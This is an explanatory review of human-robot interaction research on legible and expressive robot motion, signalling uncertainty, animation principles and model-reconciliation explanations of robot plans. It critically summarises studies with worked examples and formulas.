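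In the kitchen, 87 percent of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, that the language model receives an accurate description of the objects, and that people answer correctly. It therefore covers uncertainty about which action is right, but not errors of perception or physical inability. If the robot's camera identifies the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo might not ask for help.

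The guarantee also holds only on average across many scenes, so a robot could meet it while failing often in a rare and dangerous kind of scene. KnowNo doesn't weigh the harm from a mistake against the inconvenience of a question. It treats putting a metal bowl in the microwave the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl, unless someone sets a different failure rate for each kind of task.

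Work from 2026 addresses some of what KnowNo leaves out. Bector and colleagues address how to show perceptual doubt, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes a comparable check for physical risk. For each action, the robot would predict a lower bound on its safety margin, such as how far the contact force stays below an allowed limit. In tests, the actual margin should fall below this bound no more often than a chosen rate. The robot would act only if the bound is above zero, and otherwise switch to a safe fallback. The paper also recommends testing whether a robot stops being cautious once its uncertainty is resolved. It doesn't test these proposals experimentally.

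### Motion or speech

A robot can signal doubt as soon as it slows down, but the full motion may take longer than asking a question. In the animations by Bector and colleagues, the hesitant arm paused five times for 1.67 seconds each, more than 8 seconds in total. Asking "The green cup or the blue one?" takes about two seconds. Motion is therefore faster only if the person understands the first pause.

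Speech is more precise than motion because it can name the options or the cause of a failure. Kwon and colleagues compared the robot's attempts only with another kind of motion, so a short sentence such as "This cup is too heavy for me" might have worked as well or better. Words are less precise about degrees of doubt. Bector and colleagues cite a study by Bartneck and Moltchanova in which phrases such as "likely" matched numerical probabilities only imperfectly.

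Motion and speech can also contradict each other. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that nonverbal signs of uncertainty outweigh verbal ones in communication between people. A robot that says it is sure while moving hesitantly may therefore seem unsure. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends making the motion as clear as possible, adding other signals if it remains ambiguous, and having the robot give way or ask when motion can't resolve the ambiguity.

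Showing doubt can lower people's opinion of a robot. In *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories* (2025), people judged an arm that moved hesitantly to be less competent. The motion was meant to show that the robot might fail, so this effect was intended. But the same motion would mislead people if the robot could easily do the task and was only unsure which cup the person wanted.

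Showing doubt too often also makes it less informative. Suppose a robot hesitates on all 10 of the tasks it would get wrong out of 100. If it also hesitates on 9 of the 90 it would get right, about half of its hesitations precede a real mistake. If it hesitates on 45 of those 90, fewer than one in five do, and people may reasonably start to ignore its hesitations.

The higher trust ratings that Kwon and colleagues found don't rule this out, because the raters had watched videos of a robot that really couldn't do the task and hadn't yet experienced its false alarms.

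## What do animation principles contribute to readable robots?

Designers can use animation principles to show that a robot is about to act, how sure it is and whether it has succeeded. In several tests, the principles made robots seem more natural, more approachable or safer. There is less evidence that they help people recognize a robot's goal sooner, and one form of anticipation can delay recognition.

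In 1981, the Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston published twelve principles for making drawn characters seem alive and their actions easy to follow. Five of them matter most for readable robots.

| Principle | What the animator does | What it tells a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Puts a preparatory movement before the action, such as a pitcher's wind-up | That an action is coming, and often which one |
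| Exaggeration | Enlarges the most telling part of a movement | What the action is |
| Slow in and slow out | Speeds up gradually and slows down gradually | When a movement is starting or about to end |
| Timing | Changes how fast a movement unfolds along its path | How heavy an object is, or how sure the character is |
| Staging | Arranges the scene so that one thing stands out | Where to look |

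*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) retells an example from Pixar's John Lasseter of a character who wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap. The character's eyes go to the cheese well before the hand does, because snatching it is a big decision. When something surprises a character, the body moves first. The order of movement therefore shows whether the character planned the action.

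Rudolf Laban, a dance theorist, developed a system for describing human movement. Its Effort factors describe how a movement is done, each on a scale between two poles:

- Weight runs from strong to light.
- Time runs from sudden to sustained.
- Space runs from direct to indirect.
- Flow runs from bound (tightly controlled) to free.

Reaching for a cup with a strong, sudden, direct movement looks more decisive than reaching with a light, sustained, indirect one. For the uncertainty signals described earlier, Bector and colleagues calculate commitment from Weight and Time, and vigilance from Flow and Space.

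Even a robot without a face or limbs can express some of these qualities through its path. *Expressive path shape (swagger)* represents the Space factor through the shape of a mobile robot's path and the robot's orientation along it. In a video study, simple changes to these features affected how people perceived the robot's task, focus and confidence. *Adapting the Laban Effort System to Design Affect-Communicating Locomotion Path for a Flying Robot* (Sharma, 2013) applied the Effort factors to a flying robot to convey moods and emotions.

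### Showing thought before an action

Robots often stay still while computing a movement, then start abruptly. Takayama and colleagues report that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a computing robot for an idle one, and that some have narrowly avoided being hit by a robot's arm.

Dooley, a professional animator at Pixar, made clips of the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. In each clip, it opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered someone into a room or asked for help plugging itself in. In some clips, the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before it acted. In some, it reacted to the outcome, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure. Each of the 273 online viewers saw all four tasks, either with or without forethought and either with or without reactions.

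People were surer of their interpretations when the robot showed forethought (5.69 versus 5.20 on a seven-point scale), but they were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.37). This could be a problem because someone who is sure of a wrong interpretation has less reason to keep watching.

However, the measure of accuracy was crude. An answer counted as correct only if it contained one of two verbs, which for the ushering scene were "direct" and "greet." Someone who wrote that the robot was showing a guest in would have been marked wrong. Only 29 percent of answers about that scene counted as correct, compared with 84 percent for the door scene. Viewers could also replay the clips, and the researchers didn't measure how quickly people understood them, so the study couldn't show whether forethought helped people understand sooner.

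Reactions made the robot seem smarter, raising its average rating from 3.86 to 4.72. Succeeding instead of failing made almost the same difference (3.86 to 4.74). A reaction to failure is useful because it shows the person that the robot has detected the problem. But if the reaction also makes the robot seem more capable than it is, people may rely on the robot too much.

### Two kinds of anticipation

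A robot can use anticipation to signal what it is about to do. It can wind up before the action, which takes extra time, or reach the most revealing pose earlier in the motion, which gives the viewer information sooner.

*Anticipation in Robot Motion* (Gielniak and Thomaz, 2011) presents a program that changes a gesture so that the pose that conveys its meaning comes earlier. The program groups the gesture's frames by the direction the palm faces and treats the largest group as the gesture's "symbol," such as the raised palm in a stop gesture. It then finds a shorter sequence of poses from the start to the symbol and smooths the transitions.

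First, 224 people labeled still frames from 13 gestures by a humanoid robot. They recognized 12 of the gestures most often from the frame closest to the symbol. The exception was reaching, the gesture that matters most for assistance. No more than 25 percent of people recognized it from any single frame, probably because reaching is hard to tell from placing without context.

In a second experiment, 82 people watched videos of six familiar gestures and stopped each video when they could label the gesture. Correct answers came 697 milliseconds sooner on average with the anticipatory versions. This comparison excludes wrong answers, but a third experiment with 210 people supports the result. People labeled the anticipatory versions more accurately when the video stopped between 40 and 100 percent of the way to the symbol. For later stopping points, the difference was no longer significant,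 since both versions had shown enough of the gesture.

Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014), in *Communication of Intent in Assistive Free Flyers*, tested a wind-up in which a simulated flying robot first flew backward by 30 percent of the distance to its destination. The 85 participants each watched ten clips, paused each clip when they thought they knew where the robot was going, and chose among four answers. Wind-ups significantly lowered the combined score for speed and accuracy (p < 0.001).

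Szafir and colleagues attribute this mainly to the longer path. They say the wind-up lengthens the flight by 33 percent, but the robot also has to fly back over the same stretch, so the increase is 60 percent.

The direction of a wind-up may also matter. In the earlier example with two objects on a table, backing away from the true goal by 30 percent of the distance would lower that goal's probability from 0.50 to 0.40. Under the observer model, a wind-up is therefore slight evidence for the wrong object. People who know the convention from cartoons or sport may interpret it correctly, but they still have to wait for the robot to reverse direction.

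### Smooth starts and stops

Slow in and slow out, also called easing, worked better in the same online study. It raised the combined score across all clips (p = 0.009) but lowered the score when viewers watched the robot approach another person (p = 0.022). When the robot avoided a person, easing combined with a curved path did significantly better than unmodified flight.

Szafir and colleagues then had 24 people watch a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, scan codes around a room. It flew once with plain movements and once with the best-scoring modifications from the online study. People rated the modified flight as more natural (p = 0.032) and safer (p = 0.033), and they preferred the operator they believed was flying it (p = 0.001). The modified flight combined easing, curves and a wind-up, so the study can't show which of them helped. The results are also ratings, so they don't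 show whether people recognized the robot's next target sooner.

In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues, 2020), easing alone made no significant difference to how people rated a robot. In a house equipped for robot research, 38 people helped a wheeled robot called Fetch collect dirty cups. Each person saw two rounds with easing and two in which the robot changed speed at a constant rate. Average ratings of safety, intelligence, likeability, animacy and humanlikeness were nearly the same. For example, perceived safety was 3.98 with easing and 3.93 without it on a five-point scale.

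Several factors complicated the comparison. The navigation software sometimes classified the robot as stuck and made it rotate on the spot, in 17 of 76 rounds with easing but only 4 of 76 without it. Fetch's momentum also smoothed its movement in both conditions. Participants thought the study was about handing over cups, so they may have paid little attention to how the robot sped up.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that designers may have to combine several principles to produce a noticeable effect. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, found that animation techniques generally helped people understand a robot's intentions and state. The Fetch study suggests that not every technique does this on its own.

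### What timing alone conveys

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had a robot arm hand over a cup along the same path with different timings. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot and guess what was in the cup. People often called the robot natural, careful or hesitant, and their most common guesses were "water" and "nothing."

Another 40 people rated slow and fast movements, with and without a pause. Pausing made the robot seem less confident, competent and natural. Moving faster made it seem more confident, but not significantly more competent. The cup seemed lighter when the robot moved faster, but pausing had no significant effect on how heavy it seemed. A pause may therefore be a clearer sign of doubt than slow movement.

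Zhou and colleagues explain these judgments with an observer model like the one for goals. The observer assumes that the probability of a timing depends on a hidden state, such as the robot's confidence:

P(timing | state) ∝ exp(−λ · C(timing, state)).

For confidence, the cost is

C = k · duration + 1 / final precision,

where precision is the inverse of the variance in the robot's estimate. The model assumes that the robot gets better information when it moves slowly or stops. Suppose a pause adds one unit of precision. If the robot starts with a precision of 0.5, the second term falls from 2 to 0.67. If it starts with a precision of 1, the term falls only from 1 to 0.5. The pause is worth more to the less certain robot, so an observer who sees one infers doubt.

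For weight, the second term is the object's mass multiplied by the hand's speed, added up over the movement. This term penalizes speed more when the object is heavy, so a fast movement suggests a light object.

The models' predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for confidence and 0.93 for weight. Each correlation covers only eight timings, and the researchers fitted the models to the same ratings. When they fitted the models to random data, the average correlations were 0.30 and 0.18, so the models' flexibility alone doesn't explain the match. They had not yet tested the models on new movements or checked whether a timing optimized to express doubt would look doubtful to people.

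### Designed gestures and optimized motion

Animators can make a robot more readable without a mathematical observer model. Dooley's clips included a glance before the action and a reaction after it. An optimizer using the legibility score would never produce either, because the score covers only the movement itself.

As described earlier, an optimizer produces exaggerated motion without a designer's help and adapts it to the positions of other objects. A designer who has animated a swing for one table would have to change it for the next. Zhou and colleagues show how the two approaches could be combined, by building the optimizer's observer model from people's reactions to designed movements.

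A designed gesture may not work on another robot body. The PR2 has no joint near its base that would let it lean forward to show engagement, so Dooley made it roll forward slightly. He showed confidence by raising its torso, but the animation wasn't constrained by the real robot's limits, particularly the speed of its torso lift. A quadrotor has no torso to raise, and it has to tilt before it moves, which already gives some warning. Gielniak and Thomaz's method needs a hand that turns during the gesture, so it can't improve very simple movements.

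An optimizer can plan for a new robot body if it has a suitable cost function. But that function can be hard to find, as people's differing expectations of HERB showed.

### Gaze and lights

A robot that looks at an object before reaching for it can reveal its goal before its arm moves. *Biologically Inspired Controller of Human Action* (2020) aims to make a robot legible by reproducing how people coordinate their eyes, head, torso and arm, without exaggerating the arm's movement. The arm avoids taking a longer path, but the robot's gaze can mislead people if it has to point its camera at an obstacle while reaching for something else.

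Lights can show information that a robot's body can't express, though people may have to learn what a light means. Szafir and colleagues suggested LEDs as one way for a flying robot to signal a change of direction. They later tested several added signals on two commercial flying robots in *Communicating directionality in flying robots* (2015). Three of the designs helped people predict the robot's intent significantly faster and more accurately than no signal did.

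### Expressive behavior from language models

Language models can generate expressive robot behavior without an animator designing each gesture. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) presents GenEM, a system that takes an instruction, such as silently acknowledging someone walking by, and turns it into robot code in several steps.

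1. **Human behavior.** The language model describes what a person would do, such as making eye contact and nodding.
2. **Robot behavior.** It translates this into what the robot can do, such as turning its head toward the person and displaying a pattern on its light strip.
3. **Code.** It writes a program from the robot's existing skills. The robot can reuse the result in later behaviors.
4. **Feedback.** A user can ask for changes, such as a nod as soon as the robot sees the person. The model then revises the plan or just the code.

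In the first of two online studies, 30 people (one of whom didn't finish) watched videos of a mobile robot performing ten behaviors, including nodding, asking to get past and reacting to a mistake. They compared the versions GenEM produced, with and without user feedback, to a professional animator's. They rated how sure they were of their interpretation, how hard the behavior was to understand and how competent it seemed. Across both studies, people viewed the versions revised with feedback positively, in some cases more so than the animator's.

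These ratings call for the same caution as the ratings for forethought, which made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. Mahadevan and colleagues also asked people to describe what the robot was trying to express, which tests understanding more directly.

How well people understand a robot's movement is a better standard for expressiveness than how closely it matches an expert's. Viewers preferred some generated behaviors to the animator's, but expressiveness was defined as closeness to the expert's movement, so no generated behavior could count as better.

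Bector and colleagues describe three other recent systems that build expression more directly into the robot's movements. ELEGNT, a lamp-like robot from Apple, combines functional and expressive movements to convey intention, attention and emotion. Hielscher and colleagues produce animation effects by adjusting the parameters of basic movements. La Viola and colleagues used Laban-inspired arm movements to convey emotions that observers could recognize.

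The ten behaviors in the first GenEM study mostly have conventional meanings, which a language model can learn from text. None required the robot to show which of two neighboring cups it was reaching for. How to move to show that depends on where the cups are and what the person can see, so a robot might use a language model to decide what to express and a legible motion planner to choose the path.

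## When should a robot act as people expect, and when should it explain itself?

A person can understand each of a robot's movements and still not understand why it chose that plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with Fetch, the kind of wheeled robot that collected cups in the study by Schulz and colleagues. Someone asks Fetch to move a block to another place and expects it to pick up the block, drive over and put it down. Fetch picks up the block, then tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving off. The person thinks these extra movements are unnecessary, but without them Fetch could tip over.

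A planning model lists the robot's possible actions, with what each one requires, changes and costs, along with the starting situation and the goal. Fetch plans with its own model, M_R. The person judges the plan by M_H, which is what they believe about Fetch. They don't know three facts that are in Fetch's model:

- Driving requires a tucked arm.
- Driving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

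Fetch's plan has four actions, the fewest possible in its own model, but the shortest plan in the person's model has three.

Fetch can either choose a plan closer to what the person expects or correct the person's model. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats these as complementary ways to close the gap between the robot's plan and the person's expectations. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that an explanation that refers only to the robot's own model can be useless to someone who doesn't know how the robot organizes its knowledge.

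### Choosing a plan the person would expect

Explicable planning searches the plans the robot can carry out for the one closest to what the person expects. One way to measure the distance is by cost:

distance = C(plan, M_H) − C*(M_H),

where C(plan, M_H) is the plan's cost in the person's model and C*(M_H) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The distance for Fetch's plan is 4 − 3 = 1. A plan that couldn't work in the person's model has infinite cost there.

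This formula requires knowing the person's model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) by learning from people who label a robot's actions with the tasks those actions seem to serve. A formula that depends on the type of task turns the labels into a score from 0 to 1. If the score were just the share of actions that were labeled, and people could label every action except the tuck, Fetch's plan would score 0.75.

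In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) object that people can label an action they did not expect. Someone might be surprised to see Fetch tuck its arm but still guess that it is preparing to drive.

Explicable planning can't solve the problem with the block, because every plan that works includes the tuck. The smallest possible distance is therefore 1, and Fetch has to explain itself.

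### Correcting the person's model

Chakraborti and colleagues call their approach model reconciliation. An explanation E is a set of changes that bring the person's model closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the updated model:

C(robot's plan, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

Showing that the plan works isn't enough, because the person may still have a cheaper alternative in mind.

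The robot could explain every difference between the models, but in a large model most would be irrelevant to the plan. It could instead explain only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but this might not show why the person's preferred alternative fails.

To find the shortest complete explanation, the algorithm searches through versions of the person's model. It starts with M_H, then tries every version that is one change closer to the robot's model, then two changes closer, and so on. For each version, it computes the best plan and checks whether the robot's plan is as good. The search stops at the first version that passes. To save time, it first tries changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

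For Fetch, there are three single changes to try.

| What the person learns | Cheapest plan in their updated model | Fetch's plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, drive, put down (cost 3) | Costs 4 |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, drive, put down (cost 3) | Costs 4 |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, lower torso, drive, put down (cost 4) | Doesn't work |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down (cost 4) | Costs 4, optimal |

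The shortest complete explanation is therefore that Fetch has to tuck its arm before it drives.

### Explanations that last

A short explanation can fail when the person learns more. Suppose they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso. They still believe that tucking leaves the torso raised, so they expect Fetch to tuck its arm and then lower its torso as a separate step. Fetch's plan looks wrong to them again, although everything they have learned is true.

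Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if the plan stays optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the person learns. In their example, the person learns that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. The person could still ask why Fetch doesn't lower its torso without tucking its arm, since that plan would also seem optimal. Explaining instead that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a tucked arm would be just as short and also monotonic, but it wouldn't raise this question.

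To find the shortest lasting explanation, the algorithm starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts it can leave unsaid. The plan has to stay optimal no matter how many of those facts the person lacks. If leaving out one set of facts makes the plan look suboptimal, the algorithm can skip every other set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, this reduced the search from 1,024 possible models to between 32 and 128.

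In block-stacking problems with ten differences, the shortest complete explanations contained two or three changes, and the lasting ones contained three to five. In delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five changes, so there was little to leave out. The search for short explanations also slows quickly as differences increase. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated the human models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model, so the tests don't show how long explanations would need to be to correct people's actual misconceptions.

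### Weighing an explanation against a detour

Sometimes a robot can carry out a plan close to what the person expects, but only with much more effort. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot, Fetch, that has to take a photograph inside a collapsed building. A commander outside has a map from before the collapse and expects Fetch to take a route that rubble now blocks. Fetch can clear a different passage and explain one change to the map, or take an easier route through fallen walls and explain three changes.

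Their planner, MEGA, chooses the plan and the explanation together by minimizing

number of changes explained + α · (plan's cost to the robot − cost of the robot's best plan).

The plan must work for the robot and be optimal in the person's updated model. With α = 0, the planner accepts any detour that shortens the explanation. With a high α, it chooses the robot's best plan and explains as much as that plan requires.

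The table gives averages from their user study, which used similar maps.

| Plan | Changes explained | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

If these were three options for a single task, the totals would be 2.5 for the robot's best plan, 1 + 3α for the balanced plan and 10.5α for the expected plan. The expected plan would have the lowest total for α below about 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan above 0.5. When Fetch carries the block, α makes no difference, because every plan that works needs the same explanation.

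The formula leaves out the effort a person needs to understand an explanation or check an unfamiliar plan. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding that effort to the formula.

### Actions that explain the plan

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each explanation as an action in the plan, with its own penalty. The planner keeps two versions of every fact, one for what is true and one for what the person believes. The robot can take a physical action only if the action's requirements hold in both versions, and an explanation can change what the person believes. An ordinary planning program can then plan both the robot's physical actions and its explanations.

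Physical actions can also change what the person believes. In one example, a rescue robot's moves cost 10 each, and driving through a door costs 20. If an explanation costs 1, the robot takes its best route and explains two differences between its map and the commander's. If an explanation costs 100, it goes through a door that the commander believes is locked. Opening the door shows that it was unlocked, so the robot has to explain only one blocked passage.

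Fetch can avoid some explaining in the same way. A person who watches it tuck its arm can see its torso go down. If Fetch also says that it has to tuck its arm before driving, the person knows both facts in the second lasting explanation, though Fetch stated only one.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that MEGA doesn't always find the optimal combination of plan and explanation. Their new method solved 39 of 75 planning problems within the time limit, while an approximate version of the earlier search through models solved 22. They didn't test the new method on people.

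### What people offered and accepted as explanations

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first study, 22 people took the robot's role. Each saw 12 planned routes on a correct map. For each route, they marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one.

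The 12 people with no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the shortest complete ones. People can therefore produce such explanations, but the study doesn't show that they would naturally explain plans this way, because the instructions told them to mark changes on a map. Many also added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with an alternative's. People were more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

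In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. They judged whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable, gaining 50 points for a correct answer and losing 20 for a wrong one. They could also give up 5 points for an explanation, which listed changes to their map.

People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But everyone could ask for an explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without one.

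People asked for explanations much less often when the route was already optimal on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. They may have been unsure of their own judgment or reluctant to risk points. The reported numbers need checking, because the paper bases this comparison on 447 cases, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would give only 324. MEGA's evaluation reports the same participants and figures, so it isn't independent evidence.

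### How explicable, legible and predictable behavior relate

The taxonomy of Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues distinguishes the three properties by what the observer is unsure about. A legible plan narrows down the robot's possible goals. An explicable plan fits what the observer expects for a goal they already know. A predictable plan, as in Fisac and colleagues' work, lets the observer anticipate the robot's remaining actions. Predictable motion is therefore closer to an explicable plan than to a predictable one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores a plan as more predictable when the observer's model contains fewer ways to finish it.

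A plan can have one of these properties without another. If Fetch can drive around a table equally well on either side, both routes are explicable, but the person can't predict which one it will take. If Fetch first makes a pointless detour into a corridor with only one exit, the person can predict the rest of its route, but the plan as a whole isn't explicable.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, combine the three properties in one observer model. The observer considers several possible models of the robot, plus an "unknown" one in which it might do anything. After seeing some behavior, they update the probability of each model with Bayes' rule. The scores are proportional to these probabilities:

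- explicability: 1 − P(unknown model | behavior)
- legibility: P(known models with the true goal | behavior)
- predictability: P(robot's actual remaining actions | behavior)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the person gives the unknown model a probability of 0.01 before Fetch tucks its arm. They think the Fetch they know would do this with probability 0.001, while an unknown robot would do it with probability 0.1. After the tuck, the probability of the unknown model rises to 0.50, so explicability falls to 0.50. If an explanation had first raised the probability of a tuck under the known model to 0.9, explicability would have stayed above 0.99.

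In this account, behavior is explicable if it fits any model the person has in mind, even a wrong one. Only some of those models have the true goal, so behavior can't be more legible than it is explicable. The account therefore gives a very wide swing a lower legibility score, unlike the original observer model for legible motion.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested three predictions online, using pictures of a robot's path through an office. First, 22 people rated a path as slightly more surprising when the robot had more good alternatives (8.2 versus 7.6 out of 10, p = 0.04). Second, people were about as surprised by a path that fitted two goals as by a path that fitted only one (p = 0.4). The researchers had predicted this, but a nonsignificant result from groups of about 30 is weak evidence that there is no difference.

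The third test compared a direct path toward coffee with a roundabout one after which the robot could no longer reach the only other named goal, the mail. By the usual definition of legibility, the roundabout path should clearly indicate coffee, but 27 of 30 people said the robot was going for neither. With the direct path, 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee. The pictures also showed a plant and a trash bin, so some people who answered "neither" may have thought the robot was heading for one of those, rather than finding its behavior inexplicable.

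### Imperfect planners and unknown models

Most of these methods assume that the person can work out the best plan in their own model. But some people asked about routes that were already optimal on their maps, which suggests that they couldn't. Chakraborti and colleagues propose allowing for nearly optimal plans, and Sreedharan and colleagues' Bayesian account can model an observer who expects the robot to be noisily rational. Neither change helps someone who has all the facts but can't see what follows from them. For that person, Fetch might do better to explain what would happen if it drove with its arm out.

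The methods also usually assume the robot knows what the person believes. It could learn this from people's feedback, but Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues doubt that a model learned from many people will fit any one of them. Feedback can also mix expectations with preferences. Someone who says they don't expect a robot to vacuum at night may mean they don't want it to.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers the assumption unrealistic in assistance, because people would find it too much work to describe everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict how the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the person's question and the robot's data. For example, someone who asks why Fetch is folding its arm probably doesn't know about the risk of tipping. But if the language model is wrong about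 what the person misunderstands, the explanation may be true and still not answer the question.

Sometimes no plan works, so the robot has no optimal plan to justify. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) applies model reconciliation to this case by finding a set of constraints that can't all be met, but could be if any one were dropped. For example, Fetch might have 50 percent of its battery left but need 60 percent to drive 30 meters at 2 percent per meter. Knowing this, the person could charge it or choose a closer destination.

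The wording of an explanation may also depend on the robot's appearance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people described the explanations they would expect from three household robots. The more human the robot looked, the more often people expected its explanations to refer to mental capacities.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) offers a simpler rule for when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next, based on the person's order, common sequences and what the person has already seen. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list. Fetch would explain the tuck the first time and then stop mentioning it. In a home with several people, it would need a separate list for each person, because otherwise a visitor might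 see the tuck without hearing the explanation.

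## What happens when the robot is wrong about its observer?

A robot that misjudges its observer can plan a movement that scores well in its model of that person but conveys nothing to them, or leads them to infer the wrong object. The model includes assumptions about which movements the person considers efficient, which goals they have in mind, where they are, how closely they are watching and how they reason.

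### What people think is efficient

Some errors in the cost function are harmless. The observer infers the goal by comparing the effort of reaching for each one, so a person who overestimates every reach by the same amount still makes the same guesses. Errors do affect those guesses when people expect a different kind of movement from the one the cost function predicts, as they did with HERB.

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people a picture of HERB about to reach for a bottle, then three videos of possible reaches, and asked which one they had expected. With a standard cost function that treats all joints equally, people picked HERB's actual movement 62 percent of the time. The researchers then changed the cost function so that HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do. A new group picked the actual movement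 only 34 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. An observer model built on the changed cost function would be wrong about what people expect, even though it correctly describes how the robot moves.

### Goals the robot left out

In the example with objects at (3, 10) and (−3, 10), the detour through (3, 4) gave the true goal a probability of 0.92. Suppose there is also a plate at (8, 7), which the planner ignores because this robot never picks up plates. A person who doesn't know that would give the plate a probability of 0.57 and the true goal 0.40. If the robot took the straight path instead, the person would give the true goal 0.58. The detour would therefore mislead this person, but the robot would still calculate 0.92 for the true goal.

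Adding every visible object to the list doesn't fully solve this, because people can also conclude that the robot is pursuing none of the listed goals, as some did after very wide swings. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this with their "unknown" model, and argue that adding clutter to a scene can make legible behavior illegible.

### Where the observer is

Someone sitting to the robot's left, with their eyes about 12 degrees above the tabletop, sees forward movement at almost full length. Sideways distances shrink to about a fifth and look like small differences in height, with the farther object appearing slightly higher. The table applies the observer model to this view, ignoring perspective. In each row, the hand has moved 4 units forward.

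| Position of the hand | Probability of the true goal, seen from above | Seen from the side | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight path | 0.74 | 0.51 | 10.4 |
| 3 units to the right | 0.92 | 0.53 | 11.0 |
| 3 units up | 0.50 | 0.63 | 12.3 |
| 3 units to the right and 3 up | 0.92 | 0.65 | 12.5 |

The sideways detour is almost useless to this person. Lifting the hand helps more because the hand then seems to be heading for the higher, farther object. To signal that it was reaching for the nearer object, the robot would have to lower its hand instead, and the table would soon block it.

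Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, built a planner that makes this correction. It projects the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, and calculates the cost there:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(T(ξ))),

where T(ξ) is the projected path. The planner then climbs the legibility score as before. For a side view, it exaggerated upward instead of to the right.

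The planner also handles objects that block the person's view. While the robot is hidden, the observer model uses the point where it disappeared and the time since then to estimate where it might be. Changing the hidden part of the path can't affect the observer's guess, so the planner keeps that part nearly straight and uses the saved effort to exaggerate the robot's motion where the person can see it.

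Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both ideas with online videos, comparing paths of equal cost and duration. In one test with 94 people, a screen with a small window hid part of a point robot's route. The new planner sent the robot past the window, which made its motion more legible than under a planner that assumed full visibility (p = 0.010). The new planner also did better in a test with a side view and no screen (196 people, p = 0.040). But scores for both planners dropped near the end, when the robot moved down toward its goal and several people thought it was changing goals.

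When viewers watched a simulated arm, 44 percent of their guesses were correct with the new planner and 20 percent without it. If they were choosing between two objects, as in the other tests, random guessing would have given 50 percent. The ordinary legible motion would then have misled most viewers, and the new planner's motion would still have been no better than chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm motion alone may not be enough from some angles and suggest moving the head and torso too. Someone in the room would also have depth cues that these videos lacked.

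Pointing has the same problem. *Legible Robot Pointing* reports studies in which optimizing a robot's pointing gesture never made it less clear, but the benefit depended on the observer's viewpoint.

### How closely the observer is watching

A distracted person learns less from the same movement, so a robot that overestimates their attention may choose too small a swing.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* represents distraction with a single number, λ, which may also describe distracted people poorly. In the hallway experiments, distracted people moved more smoothly around a robot that signaled a passing side, even though they didn't rate it higher. The researchers suggest that people may have responded to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intended. If so, it would be wrong to model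 distraction as weakening every inference by the same factor.

### An observer who knows that the robot is signaling

Exaggeration works because people expect the robot to be roughly efficient. But a person who has worked with the robot for a week may know that it exaggerates, and so read its movements differently.

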